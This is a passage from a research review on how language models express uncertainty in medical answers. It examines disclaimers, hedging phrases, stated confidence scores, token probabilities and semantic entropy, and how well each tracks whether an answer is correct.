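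The prompt can matter more than the asker. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* (2025) compared three prompting conditions on questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames the blood vessels. In one condition, 1.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 20.0% of Gemini 1.5's contained a disclaimer or a reminder to see a professional. Gemini's shares in the other two were 69.3% and 77.3%.

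*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a student's experiment published on the online forum LessWrong, isolates the effect of one added sentence. The student asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 50 subjective questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work, and 50 factual ones. Each question had three versions, for a total of 900 replies. GPT-4o mini scored the hedging in each reply from 0 to 4.

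| Added to the question | Subjective questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invitation to share "any caveats or nuances" | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Nothing | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| A demand for "No maybes, no qualifiers" | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The first version asks for caveats and the last forbids them, so the drop from 2.38 to 0.43 partly shows that the models followed instructions. The drop from 1.59 in the neutral version to 0.43 better measures the effect of a demanding user, and it is still large. The blunt wording gave the models no more information about remote work, so a count of hedges partly measures how people phrase their questions. A comparison between topics could therefore mislead if people write differently about health than about geography.

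The experiment did not measure whether answers were correct, and its factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, were so easy that the models had little reason to hedge. It does not show whether a blunt request removes useful hedges along with useless ones.

### When severity justifies caution

A model can be right to add more caution to one answer than to another even when both are equally likely to be correct. Suppose it gives one answer about a mild rash and another about chest pain, each with a 95% chance of being right, and a doctor would catch any mistake. On a single scale of harm, the time and trouble of seeing a doctor count as 1, a wrong answer about the rash as 5, and a wrong answer about the chest pain as 1,000. The expected harm from relying on the answer is then 0.25 for the rash and 50 for the chest pain, so the patient with chest pain should see a doctor and the one with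 the rash need not.

A referral is worthwhile if the chance of an error times the harm it would cause exceeds the burden of the visit. For chest pain, even a very small chance of error is enough, so a well-designed model might refer every such patient. Its referrals would then be equally common on right and wrong answers, and a test that measured only how well they track error would rate them as useless.

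Leaving out a referral can be dangerous. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 400 real conversations, 100 from each of four countries in the Global South, and classed 128 as high-risk. In 56 of those, or 14% of the full sample, ChatGPT either answered beyond its competence without referring the user to a professional or failed to point to urgent care in a probable emergency. This suggests that the near-universal referrals in Reis and colleagues' test may not carry over to ordinary use. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey wanted stronger advice to seek care in serious cases. Disclaimers were only modestly and inconsistently linked to their willingness to get a second opinion.

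This defense supports clear referrals better than hedges. A patient told "Go to the emergency room now" knows what the severity requires, while "this might possibly be serious" may weaken the message. Most readers in Kim and colleagues' experiment took hedges as a sign that the system couldn't answer the question, so a hedge added only because a subject is grave would also mislead readers like them.

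Severity doesn't explain all the patterns above either. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 13.7% of its answers about emergencies but only 0.3% of those about medication safety, where mistakes can be serious. Reis and colleagues warn that cautious referrals could also send too many people to doctors, which is a drawback when most low-urgency cases receive a referral.

Whether a patient should see a doctor also depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong. If a mistake would be 20 times as bad as the burden of a visit, the patient should go when the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong but not when it has a 2% chance. In cases of intermediate severity, good referrals would therefore be more common on wrong answers than on right ones. Reis and colleagues have published all their cases, replies and ratings, and almost half of the cases are of intermediate urgency. Clinicians could mark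 the accuracy of those replies and check whether the models' referrals follow this pattern.

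## Whether the same hedge means the same thing across subjects

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time when it says it is "fairly certain" about history. Someone who has noticed this might read "fairly certain" the same way in an answer about a drug. That works only if the chatbot's "fairly certain" answers are about equally accurate in both subjects. Otherwise readers would have to learn what its hedges mean in each subject, and few people check enough answers to do that.

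### The accuracy behind a phrase

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, studied this using marker confidence, their term for the share of answers containing a given epistemic marker that are correct. If a model says "fairly certain" in 200 medical answers and 140 of them are right, the marker confidence of "fairly certain" is 70% for that model and that set of questions. The measure ignores what the words mean in English. If a model said "doubtful" mainly in answers that were likely to be right, readers could learn to interpret the word that way, provided the model used it consistently in every subject.

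The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all well out of date by December 2026. The questions came from seven datasets, including MedMCQA for medicine and CaseHOLD for law. They prompted the models to answer with a letter or a yes or no, plus a single epistemic marker. The study therefore covers phrases that models use on request, which may differ from their unprompted hedges.

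Liu and colleagues tested whether marker confidence carries over by measuring it on one set of questions and using it to predict accuracy on another. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points when both sets came from the same dataset and 17.7 points when they came from different ones. The error was only 6.3 points within MedMCQA and 9.5 within CaseHOLD, so a model's accuracy when it used a phrase on some medical questions was a fair guide to its accuracy with that phrase on similar ones. As with other calibration scores, though, a low error doesn't show that the phrases help readers pick out the wrong answers.

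Two other results are less favorable to the markers. A marker's accuracy rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with a mean correlation of 0.76. The ranking of markers by accuracy also barely carried over from one dataset to another. The correlation between rankings of the same markers on two datasets averaged 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Liu and colleagues conclude that models' markers are unreliable as expressions of confidence.

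They also measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. A single marker's accuracy varied by 0.23 across datasets, and the accuracies of different markers within one dataset varied by 0.20, so the dataset mattered about as much as the phrase. Among markers that appeared at least 100 times, the figures were 0.24 and 0.12, so the dataset mattered about twice as much. Some of the drop from 0.20 to 0.12 must come from removing noise, since an accuracy based on ten answers has a margin of error of about 23 points. Some may also come from excluding phrases that express strong doubt, if models rarely use them.

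One of their criticisms seems unfair. They expected some markers to have an accuracy near zero, and found markers below 10% in only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset. But the questions offered two to five options, so a blind guess would be right 20% to 50% of the time, and a model would have to do much worse than guessing for a marker to fall below 10%.

### A stable signal moves with the base rate

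A model that used its markers with perfect consistency would also show a high correlation, so the correlation of 0.76 alone is not evidence of inconsistency. Suppose "I'm sure" appears in 30% of a model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, whatever the subject. "I'm not sure" appears in 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and the rest have no marker. An answer with "I'm sure" then has three times the subject's usual odds of being right, and an answer with "I'm not sure" has a third of those odds. The table shows the accuracy of answers with each phrase in a hard, a medium and an easy subject.

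| All answers | "I'm sure" | No marker | "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% right | 75% right | 50% right | 25% right |
| 70% right | 88% right | 70% right | 44% right |
| 90% right | 96% right | 90% right | 75% right |

Answers hedged with "I'm not sure" are 25% accurate in the hard subject and 75% accurate in the easy one, although the model uses the phrase the same way in both. Across the three rows, each phrase's accuracy correlates at about 0.99 with overall accuracy. If the phrases carried no information, the correlation would be 1, because each phrase's accuracy would equal the overall accuracy. We therefore can't use a high correlation to tell whether the phrases carry a consistent signal or no information.

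The calibration error across datasets has the same weakness. Someone who learned what these phrases meant in the hard subject and applied them to the easy one would be off by 36 points on average, only slightly less than the 40 points for empty phrases. The 17.7 points that Liu and colleagues found could come largely from differences in how hard the datasets were.

Doctors face this problem with diagnostic tests, because a positive result is less likely to be correct where the disease is rare. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) teaches eye doctors to address it with likelihood ratios. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* explains that these ratios don't depend on how common the disease is.

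Researchers can calculate such a ratio from marker confidence. If a marker's accuracy is *a* and the model's overall accuracy on the dataset is *A*, the marker multiplies the odds of a right answer by:

[*a*/(1 − *a*)] / [*A*/(1 − *A*)]

Suppose answers marked "fairly certain" are right 80% of the time on a dataset where the model gets 80% right overall, and 60% of the time on one where it gets 40% right overall. Dividing the odds that a marked answer is right by the odds for all answers gives a ratio of 1 on the first dataset and 2.25 on the second. The phrase helps a reader predict whether an answer is right only on the second dataset, even though marked answers are less accurate there. Liu and colleagues report accuracies but not these ratios, so their averages don't show whether how informative a marker is changed or only the difficulty of the questions.

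The ratios wouldn't necessarily stay constant, either. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, the accuracy of a medical test is independent of how common the disease is only if nothing but the disease affects the result. A hard dataset might contain more trick questions, which a language model gets wrong without showing doubt. The model's hedges would then be a weaker sign of error on that dataset, and readers would need to know that.

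The ranking result is stronger evidence against the markers. If each marker's ratio were the same everywhere, the markers would stay in the same order, as they do in the table above, but the correlation is only 0.21. Chance probably lowers it, because a phrase that a model used ten times counts as much as one it used thousands of times, and near-synonyms can swap places. But the average was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only markers with at least 100 uses, so rare phrases can't be the whole explanation.

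The order of the phrases can also change within a subject. Liu and colleagues compared the rankings for an easy and a hard set of mathematics questions and found a correlation of 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. Both values are low, though higher than the models' averages across all pairs of datasets (0.12 and 0.11). A change in difficulty seems enough to reorder many of the phrases.

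People already partly adjust for base rates. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, listeners took the same phrase to mean a higher chance when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. A reader who knew how often a chatbot was right in each subject could interpret its hedges in the same way, but most readers don't know that.

Language models seem to make a related adjustment. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models assigned the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they judged true. If researchers use a model to score how confident an answer sounds, it could give higher scores to answers it identifies as correct, which would make the hedges appear to track error better than they do.

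### Confidence in place of correctness

A model can be sure of an answer and still be wrong, so its phrases might reflect its own certainty consistently even though their accuracy varied between datasets. Liu and Cohan (a different Liu) tested this by comparing the phrases with internal confidence, an estimate of how certain the model is, instead of with correctness.

To estimate a marker's internal confidence, they asked the model the same question again, taking 20 more answers for each sentence in the original answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each new answer contradicted the sentence. A contradiction counted as 1, an unclear case as 0.5 and agreement as 0. The sentence's score was 1 minus the average, so a sentence that 5 of the 20 answers contradicted and 15 supported would score 0.75. The marker's internal confidence is the average score of the sentences that contain it. On a sample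 of 300, the judge agreed with people 98% of the time.

The 13 models ranged from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded. None of the 11 datasets is devoted to medicine or law, although MMLU includes questions on both. The datasets differ mainly in difficulty and kind of task, so the results are only indirect evidence about differences between subjects.

The values for Qwen3-32B show the pattern well:

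| Dataset | "Likely" | "Might" | "Possibly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Within each of the 11 datasets, "possibly" came with less confidence than "likely". But "possibly" on science questions came with more confidence than "likely" on obscure facts. A reader who knew the kind of question could therefore learn something from the choice between the two words, but would go badly wrong by assigning either word one fixed percentage across subjects.

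Across all 13 models, using a marker's average to predict the confidence of new sentences gave a typical error of 0.12 within the same dataset and 0.20 on a different one. Relative variation averaged 0.24 for a single marker across datasets and 0.20 for different markers within a dataset. Liu and colleagues found almost the same relative variation in accuracy (0.23 and 0.20), though the two studies shared only one model and used mostly different questions.

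Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the narrowest spread among markers within a dataset, at 0.08. Liu and Cohan argue that narrow spreads don't only reflect a lack of variety in the models' confidence, because individual scores usually ran from 0 to 1 on each dataset. But a few very uncertain sentences are enough to produce that range. If a model's confidence was very high for nearly every sentence, its markers would have similar averages however closely they tracked its confidence.

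The larger models' markers fell into several clusters of confidence, which suggests that these models distinguish a few levels of certainty, not a separate level for each of dozens of phrases. In Liu and Cohan's plots for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, wrong answers generally contained markers with lower internal confidence than right answers did. That is a form of error tracking, though both models had instructions to hedge.

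### Why the two studies differ on ranking

In Liu and Cohan's main results, the order of the markers looks much steadier. The correlation between rankings on different datasets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, with a median of 0.77. But they counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and when they left it out, the median fell to 0.39. For GPT-5 the correlation dropped from 0.83 to 0.33, and for Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03. The correlation rose for only two of the 13 models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B.

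A single category can have this much influence when two datasets share only a few markers. Suppose they share five, including "no hedge". If "no hedge" ranks first in both and the other four fall in random order, the correlation still averages 0.5.

Liu and colleagues also counted the absence of a marker as a marker, so that choice can't explain the difference by itself. But a missing marker meant different things under the two prompts. Liu and colleagues told models to include a marker in every answer, so a model that left it out had failed to follow the instruction. Liu and Cohan told models to hedge but to use at most one marker per sentence, so a model could leave out the hedge when its confidence was high.

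Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies. Its ranking correlation was 0.11 in the first study. In the second, it was 0.46 with the "no hedge" category and 0.18 without it. For this model, at least, removing that category eliminates most of the difference between the two studies.

Some of the remaining difference probably arises because average internal confidence is estimated more precisely than accuracy. An answer is either right or wrong, so a marker's accuracy over ten answers can have a standard error of up to 0.16. Internal confidence takes intermediate values, and for Qwen3-32B its standard deviation within a marker was usually below 0.2. The average over ten sentences then has a standard error of about 0.06 or less, so chance would change the ranking less often.

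A steady ranking by internal confidence would also be less useful to readers than a ranking by accuracy. If a model consistently has high internal confidence in a false answer, it can leave out the hedge every time and still score well on Liu and Cohan's measure.

Together the two studies suggest that readers can learn more from whether an answer contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains. Someone comparing a chatbot's answers on different subjects probably shouldn't read much into a switch from "possibly" to "might".

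### When the subject or the listener changes

Ulmer and colleagues looked at subjects more directly by asking six commercial models 100 questions from each subject area they took from MMLU. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were at least a generation old by December 2026. The prompt let a model express its confidence as a percentage, in words, or not at all.

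The link between markers and correctness varied sharply between subjects, even for the same model. Ulmer and colleagues measured it with Yule's Y, which, unlike marker confidence, doesn't change with the base rate. If a model gave twice as many right answers with each kind of marker and the same number of wrong ones, its Y would stay the same. Differences in Y between subjects therefore can't come from overall accuracy alone.

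But they can easily come from chance. Y counts only answers with a hedge or a strengthening marker, and 100 questions may yield few wrong answers that contain either. Suppose a model chooses between the two by coin toss, and only three of its wrong answers in each subject contain one. In a quarter of subjects, all three will get the same kind, and Y will be exactly 1 or −1, provided the right answers include both kinds. Small samples can be expected to produce extremes like those Ulmer and colleagues report, which range from perfect use of markers to the reverse.

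Their word list is another problem for comparisons between subjects. It counts "evidence", "proof", "conviction" and "axiom" as strengthening markers. But in an answer about criminal law, "conviction" is more likely to mean a guilty verdict than a firm belief, and "proof" is an ordinary word in mathematics. Some of the variation between subjects may therefore come from vocabulary that has nothing to do with confidence. The list also counts "likely" as a strengthening marker, while most of the other studies count it as a hedge.

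In a second experiment, Ulmer and colleagues asked the same models the same 250 trivia questions in each of nine social settings. The model played, for example, an employee trying to impress the boss, a suspect under interrogation, a parent talking to a child, or a citizen at an audience with a monarch.

In the neutral setting, most models either didn't state their confidence or stated it in only one form, words or numbers. In the monarch setting, they almost always stated it, often in both forms at once. The link between markers and correctness also changed with the setting, and so did the calibration of the percentages. Across the experiments on roles and subjects, calibration errors reached 44%.

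The questions were the same, so differences in difficulty can't explain these changes. The result fits linguists' finding that people hedge more with someone of higher status. Some of the change may again come from the word list, which includes "Of course!" as a strengthening marker even when it is only polite. The role descriptions also specified how the models should present themselves, for instance as "rigorous and knowledgeable" at a scientific conference. The experiment shows that the meaning of a hedge can shift with the setting, but few people ask a chatbot questions in this way, so it doesn't show how much the meaning shifts in everyday use.

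### The same probability in six settings

None of these experiments shows whether a model that uses different words in medicine estimates a different probability of being right there or puts the same probability into different words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) isolated how a model puts probabilities into words by supplying the probabilities.

The researchers simulated forecasts centered on ten probabilities from 5% to 95% and presented each as a list of 100 numbers. The model chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and a separate term for how uncertain the forecast was. The same forecasts appeared in six settings: floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights.

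Of the nine models, GPT-5.4 was by far the best at describing likelihood, scoring 0.96 out of 1. It gave each probability a single term, and the setting made almost no difference. Its terms were close to a published expert scale, with an average error of 8 percentage points. The other eight, mostly small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 0.18 and 0.78. Their scores changed with the setting, but neither high stakes nor whether the event affected one person or many consistently raised or lowered them.

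The models were much worse at describing how uncertain a forecast was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, or 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the forecast's variance. Like the other models, it kept to moderate terms such as "somewhat certain" regardless of how precise the forecast was.

A model's score rises if it chooses stronger terms as the probability rises, and falls for each term it never uses. A model would therefore lose points for avoiding "virtually certain" in a cancer case, even if its caution was reasonable. The scoring also compares the order of terms only within each setting, so a model could do well in both gambling and cancer cases while using "likely" for 60% in one and 40% in the other. GPT-5.4's use of one term for each probability is therefore better evidence of a stable vocabulary than its score is.

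Open-ended replies may be less stable. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested how chatbots interpret words such as "rare" and "common" for medical risks. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, the chatbots in that study were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

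GPT-5.4's result shows that a model can use words with the same meaning for cancer and restaurants when given the probability and a fixed list of terms. When it answers a medical question, it has neither, and it must first estimate how likely its answer is to be right. If its hedges then mean different things in different subjects, that estimate is a likely cause.

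## Percentages, token probabilities and reasoning text on medical questions

Language models don't hedge most of their wrong answers, but they might still have information about their errors that their wording doesn't show. Researchers have looked for it in the percentages models state when asked, the probabilities they compute while writing, and the reasoning some models write out before they answer.

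### Stated confidence against token probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter is a simple measure of the model's internal confidence. A model might give "B" a probability of 0.55 and "D" 0.40, then print only "B".

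In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared token probabilities with stated confidence. In mid-2024 they asked nine models, all now well out of date, 2,522 US medical licensing questions. Each model had to reply with a letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The scores hardly varied. Each model's typical score was between 90 and 100, and all nine models usually gave scores above 80 whether they were right or wrong. The table shows the AUROC for each measure, which is how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

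| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Token probability did better than the stated score for every model. Both numbers came from the same reply, so differences in the questions or answers can't explain the gap. The models' computations contained information about their errors that was mostly missing from their stated scores.

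GPT-4o was right 95% of the time when it stated a confidence above 92 and 79% of the time when it stated less, so Bentegeac and colleagues' conclusion that stated confidence "failed to predict response accuracy" is too strong for this model. But its scores were only about as informative as a yes/no hedge. They were above 92 for 66% of its right answers and 26% of its wrong ones, and splitting them at 92 gives an AUROC of 0.70, the same as using the full range of scores.

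Token probabilities are also overconfident. The best cutoff for GPT-4o was so high that it rounds to 100%, with 98% of answers right above it and only 66% below. An answer with a token probability of 97% would therefore fall in the less reliable group, although most people would find that figure reassuring. Token probabilities were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on licensing questions from mainland China, where the AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini, which did not give outside users token probabilities at the time.

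### A gap of a few points

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to divide 100% among the answer options for each of 1,965 questions. The questions covered five specialties and consisted of 655 exam questions and two rewordings of each. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by December 2026.

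The models' stated confidence in their chosen answer averaged 76.1% when it was right and 74.4% when it was wrong. Four of the 12 models gave slightly higher confidence when they were wrong. Omar and colleagues report that GPT-4o had the largest gap, 5.4 percentage points, but their table shows a gap of 5.9 points for Llama 3 70B.

A small average gap can still separate right answers from wrong ones if the scores vary little. If a model always stated 95% when right and 90% when wrong, the five-point gap would identify every error. But GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, GPT-4o's AUROC would be about 0.60.

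The article's main text gives the accuracy for each specialty but not the confidence gap. GPT-4o was right on 84.4% of psychiatry questions and 70.9% of those in internal medicine and in surgery. Omar and colleagues report that, across the specialties, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were significantly more confident when right than when wrong, and that two Qwen2 models had similarly small gaps in several specialties.

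### High scores on nearly every answer

Patients' questions differ from exam questions. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, generated 2,000 questions that a patient might ask about a radiology report, such as where a finding is in the body. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with details such as the patient's age and once without, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked 1,200 of the grades.

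The correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124. Of the 146 answers with clinically significant errors, 129 (88.4%) had a confidence score of 8 or more.

The second figure needs to be compared with the share of all answers that scored 8 or more, which the published error rates imply was roughly 98% or 99%. The models were therefore somewhat less confident in their worst errors than in their other answers. The difference is clearest for Claude, which scored 10 of its 26 worst errors below 8, compared with only about 3% of its answers overall. A low score from Claude was a useful warning, but low scores were too rare to catch most of the errors. High scores were almost no help to a patient. Of the answers that GPT-4o mini scored at 8 or more, 16.1% were incomplete or wrong, almost exactly its overall rate.

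Shin and colleagues write that the models delivered these errors with "absolute linguistic authority", but recorded only the numbers and did not check the answers for hedges.

A model may not use the number as a measure of confidence. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports a test that asked three older models to look for fractures in children's wrist X-rays and to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each yes-or-no answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned 90 for 99.4% of the images. GPT-4o mostly gave high scores with "yes" and low scores with "no", as though the number were the chance of a fracture. Its average score was 65.4 on wrong answers and 56.1 on right ones.

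### Whether newer models do better

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested a later generation of models, all of which have also since been replaced by newer ones. It used 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions. Each model answered with an explanation, then was given its answer again and rated its confidence in it from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). The table gives averages across the specialties.

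| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-5's calibration error was half of GPT-4o's. That doesn't show that GPT-5 was better at picking out its errors, because a model can have a low calibration error and still do no better than chance at that. The article's main results include no AUROC or other measure of discrimination.

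Other studies found mixed results on discrimination. Cacioli found an overall AUROC of 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence on general exam questions, up from 0.62 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 0.65 for GPT-5.4. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six labs on questions outside medicine and found that they stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5's scores were more spread out.

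A small medical study, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), appears to show much better results. Nazzal wrote 45 artificial cases in which the patient had either Alzheimer-type decline or memory problems caused by depression. Some cases had strong evidence for one diagnosis, while others had weak, conflicting or missing evidence. Nazzal gave each case to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, with three versions of the prompt. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.876.

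That result rests on seven errors, all in cases where the evidence for Alzheimer-type decline was moderate and either conflicting or incomplete. Replacing each answer's confidence with the average for its type of case would still give an AUROC of 0.86. The model was therefore less confident on the harder types of case, which is useful, but the study provides little evidence about whether it was less confident on the particular cases it got wrong. Nazzal also compared other GPT models in an exploratory analysis and did not find that newer or stronger ones were consistently better.

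### Current models that return probabilities

Since the fall of 2026, several companies have offered "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. The system outputs these probabilities directly rather than writing them as text. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 US medical licensing questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.901.

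GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI offers in this form, gave 979 of its answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 26 of those (2.7%) were wrong. By subtraction, 111 of the other 292 answers (38%) were wrong. Someone who checked only those 292 answers would find 81% of the errors. By comparison, the unprompted hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study flagged about a quarter of the errors.

These results may not apply to the chatbot version of Luna. Freyer and colleagues note that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two versions share the same underlying network. The error rate above a cutoff of 0.90 also differed between models. It was 1.7% for Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, and 12.8% for another decision model, Solar Decide Flash.

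The same probability can also correspond to different accuracy on different tasks. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, gave Jev 172 Spanish exam questions and 52 harder case descriptions in which the right diagnosis was among the options. Among answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90%, 98.5% were right on the exam questions but only 84.6% on the cases. The second figure is very uncertain because it represents 11 of 13 answers. Across all 52 cases, however, Jev's average probability was 66% and its accuracy was 50%.

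GPT-6 Sol, which stated its probabilities in text, missed only one of the 172 exam questions. One error is too few to show how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It missed 12 of the 52 cases, and Madrid-García and colleagues found no decision model with a practical advantage over it in calibration.

Models can also signal doubt by declining to answer, but most models in *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, rarely declined. Claude Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers to 12.4% of 137 questions and declined 1.5%. The much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% and still got 24.8% wrong.

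### Calibration by specialty and question type

In the study of 20 specialties, the average calibration error across the six models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The models were also most accurate on skin and least accurate on preventive medicine, where they were systematically overconfident. Even if they had adjusted their confidence only by topic, it should have fallen further in preventive medicine than it did.

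Some of the spread is noise, because with 100 questions, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time has a margin of error of about six points. Boie and colleagues also suggest that the answers to preventive medicine questions may be more open to dispute. If the answer key were sometimes wrong, a well-calibrated model would look overconfident.

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) examined both specialty and question type. They put 1,810 questions from 11 specialties to ten open models, all old by December 2026. The models wrote out their answers, which makes token probabilities harder to use. A sentence can have a low probability because the model could have worded the same answer in many ways.

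The study's best measure of internal confidence was semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread across the options when it is asked the same question ten times. The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and rises as they scatter. In a version of the test with more random sampling, its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 across the ten models.

Models that did well on one of accuracy, calibration and discrimination often did worse on another. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B (about 89% against 85%) but worse calibrated. In obstetrics and gynecology, the small Llama 3.2 3B was right only about half the time, yet its semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's. One likely reason is that a weak model guesses, so its wrong answers vary between attempts, while a strong model tends to repeat its few mistakes.

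Questions about procedures and operations were the hardest, and those asking for definitions were mostly the easiest. Models' uncertainty scores also separated right from wrong answers less well on the harder types, where readers most need to know which answers to doubt. A medical model, OpenBioLLM 70B, had the highest accuracy on procedures (71.5%) but the worst calibration and discrimination on them.

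Testoni and Calixto also report results within each specialty for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. These results show whether internal confidence tracks error or only the topic. In every specialty except speech-language pathology, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.61 and 0.95 for all three models, so their internal confidence did track error within those specialties.

The differences between specialties are less certain. GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology, but it missed only about 15 of 145 questions in each, so the difference could be due to chance. In speech-language pathology, every model from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4.1 scored close to 30%, which may point to a faulty answer key. The calibration figures there also look wrong. GPT-4.1 was right 31% of the time and its semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, yet its published calibration score,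 an average of two error measures, was a nearly perfect 0.016. A signal that cannot separate right from wrong answers should score about 0.11 at best.

### Signs of doubt in the reasoning

Repeating a question ten times is slow and expensive, so Testoni and Calixto also looked for signs of uncertainty in a single reply. They used two models that write out their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, and measured the length of the reasoning, the number of self-directed questions in it, and the number of times "Wait" appeared. They fitted a regression on 40% of the questions to predict whether an answer was correct, then tested it on the other 60%. The table shows the AUROCs for the six more common specialties.

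| Signal | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.735 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.686 | 0.773 |
| Three features of the reasoning | 0.793 | 0.769 |
| Semantic entropy (ten answers) | 0.837 | 0.861 |

The reasoning text predicted errors, and for DeepSeek it did so nearly as well as semantic entropy. For s1.1, it did no better than the probability of the whole answer and added little in the less common specialties.

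The regression may not have measured doubt. Both models made more errors when their reasoning was longer, but length is not a hedge. For a given length, more uses of "Wait" went with errors in DeepSeek but with correct answers in s1.1. The word may mark a problem the model can't resolve in DeepSeek's reasoning and a useful check in s1.1's. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), a method for scoring uncertainty in reasoning, similarly separates hedging words from checking words. It builds both lists separately for each model because models express doubt in different words.

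Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, counted phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "however" in the reasoning of three small models on 2,000 rare-disease cases. They call these phrases self-corrections, although "however" often isn't one. One model had 8 billion parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion and had learned from its reasoning. The ratio compares the average number of phrases in wrong and right answers.

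| Model | Accuracy | Phrases per answer | Ratio, wrong to right (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 15.5% | 0.28 | 1.47 (1.10–2.06) |
| Small model, original training text | 17.2% | 0.83 | 1.51 (1.30–1.79) |
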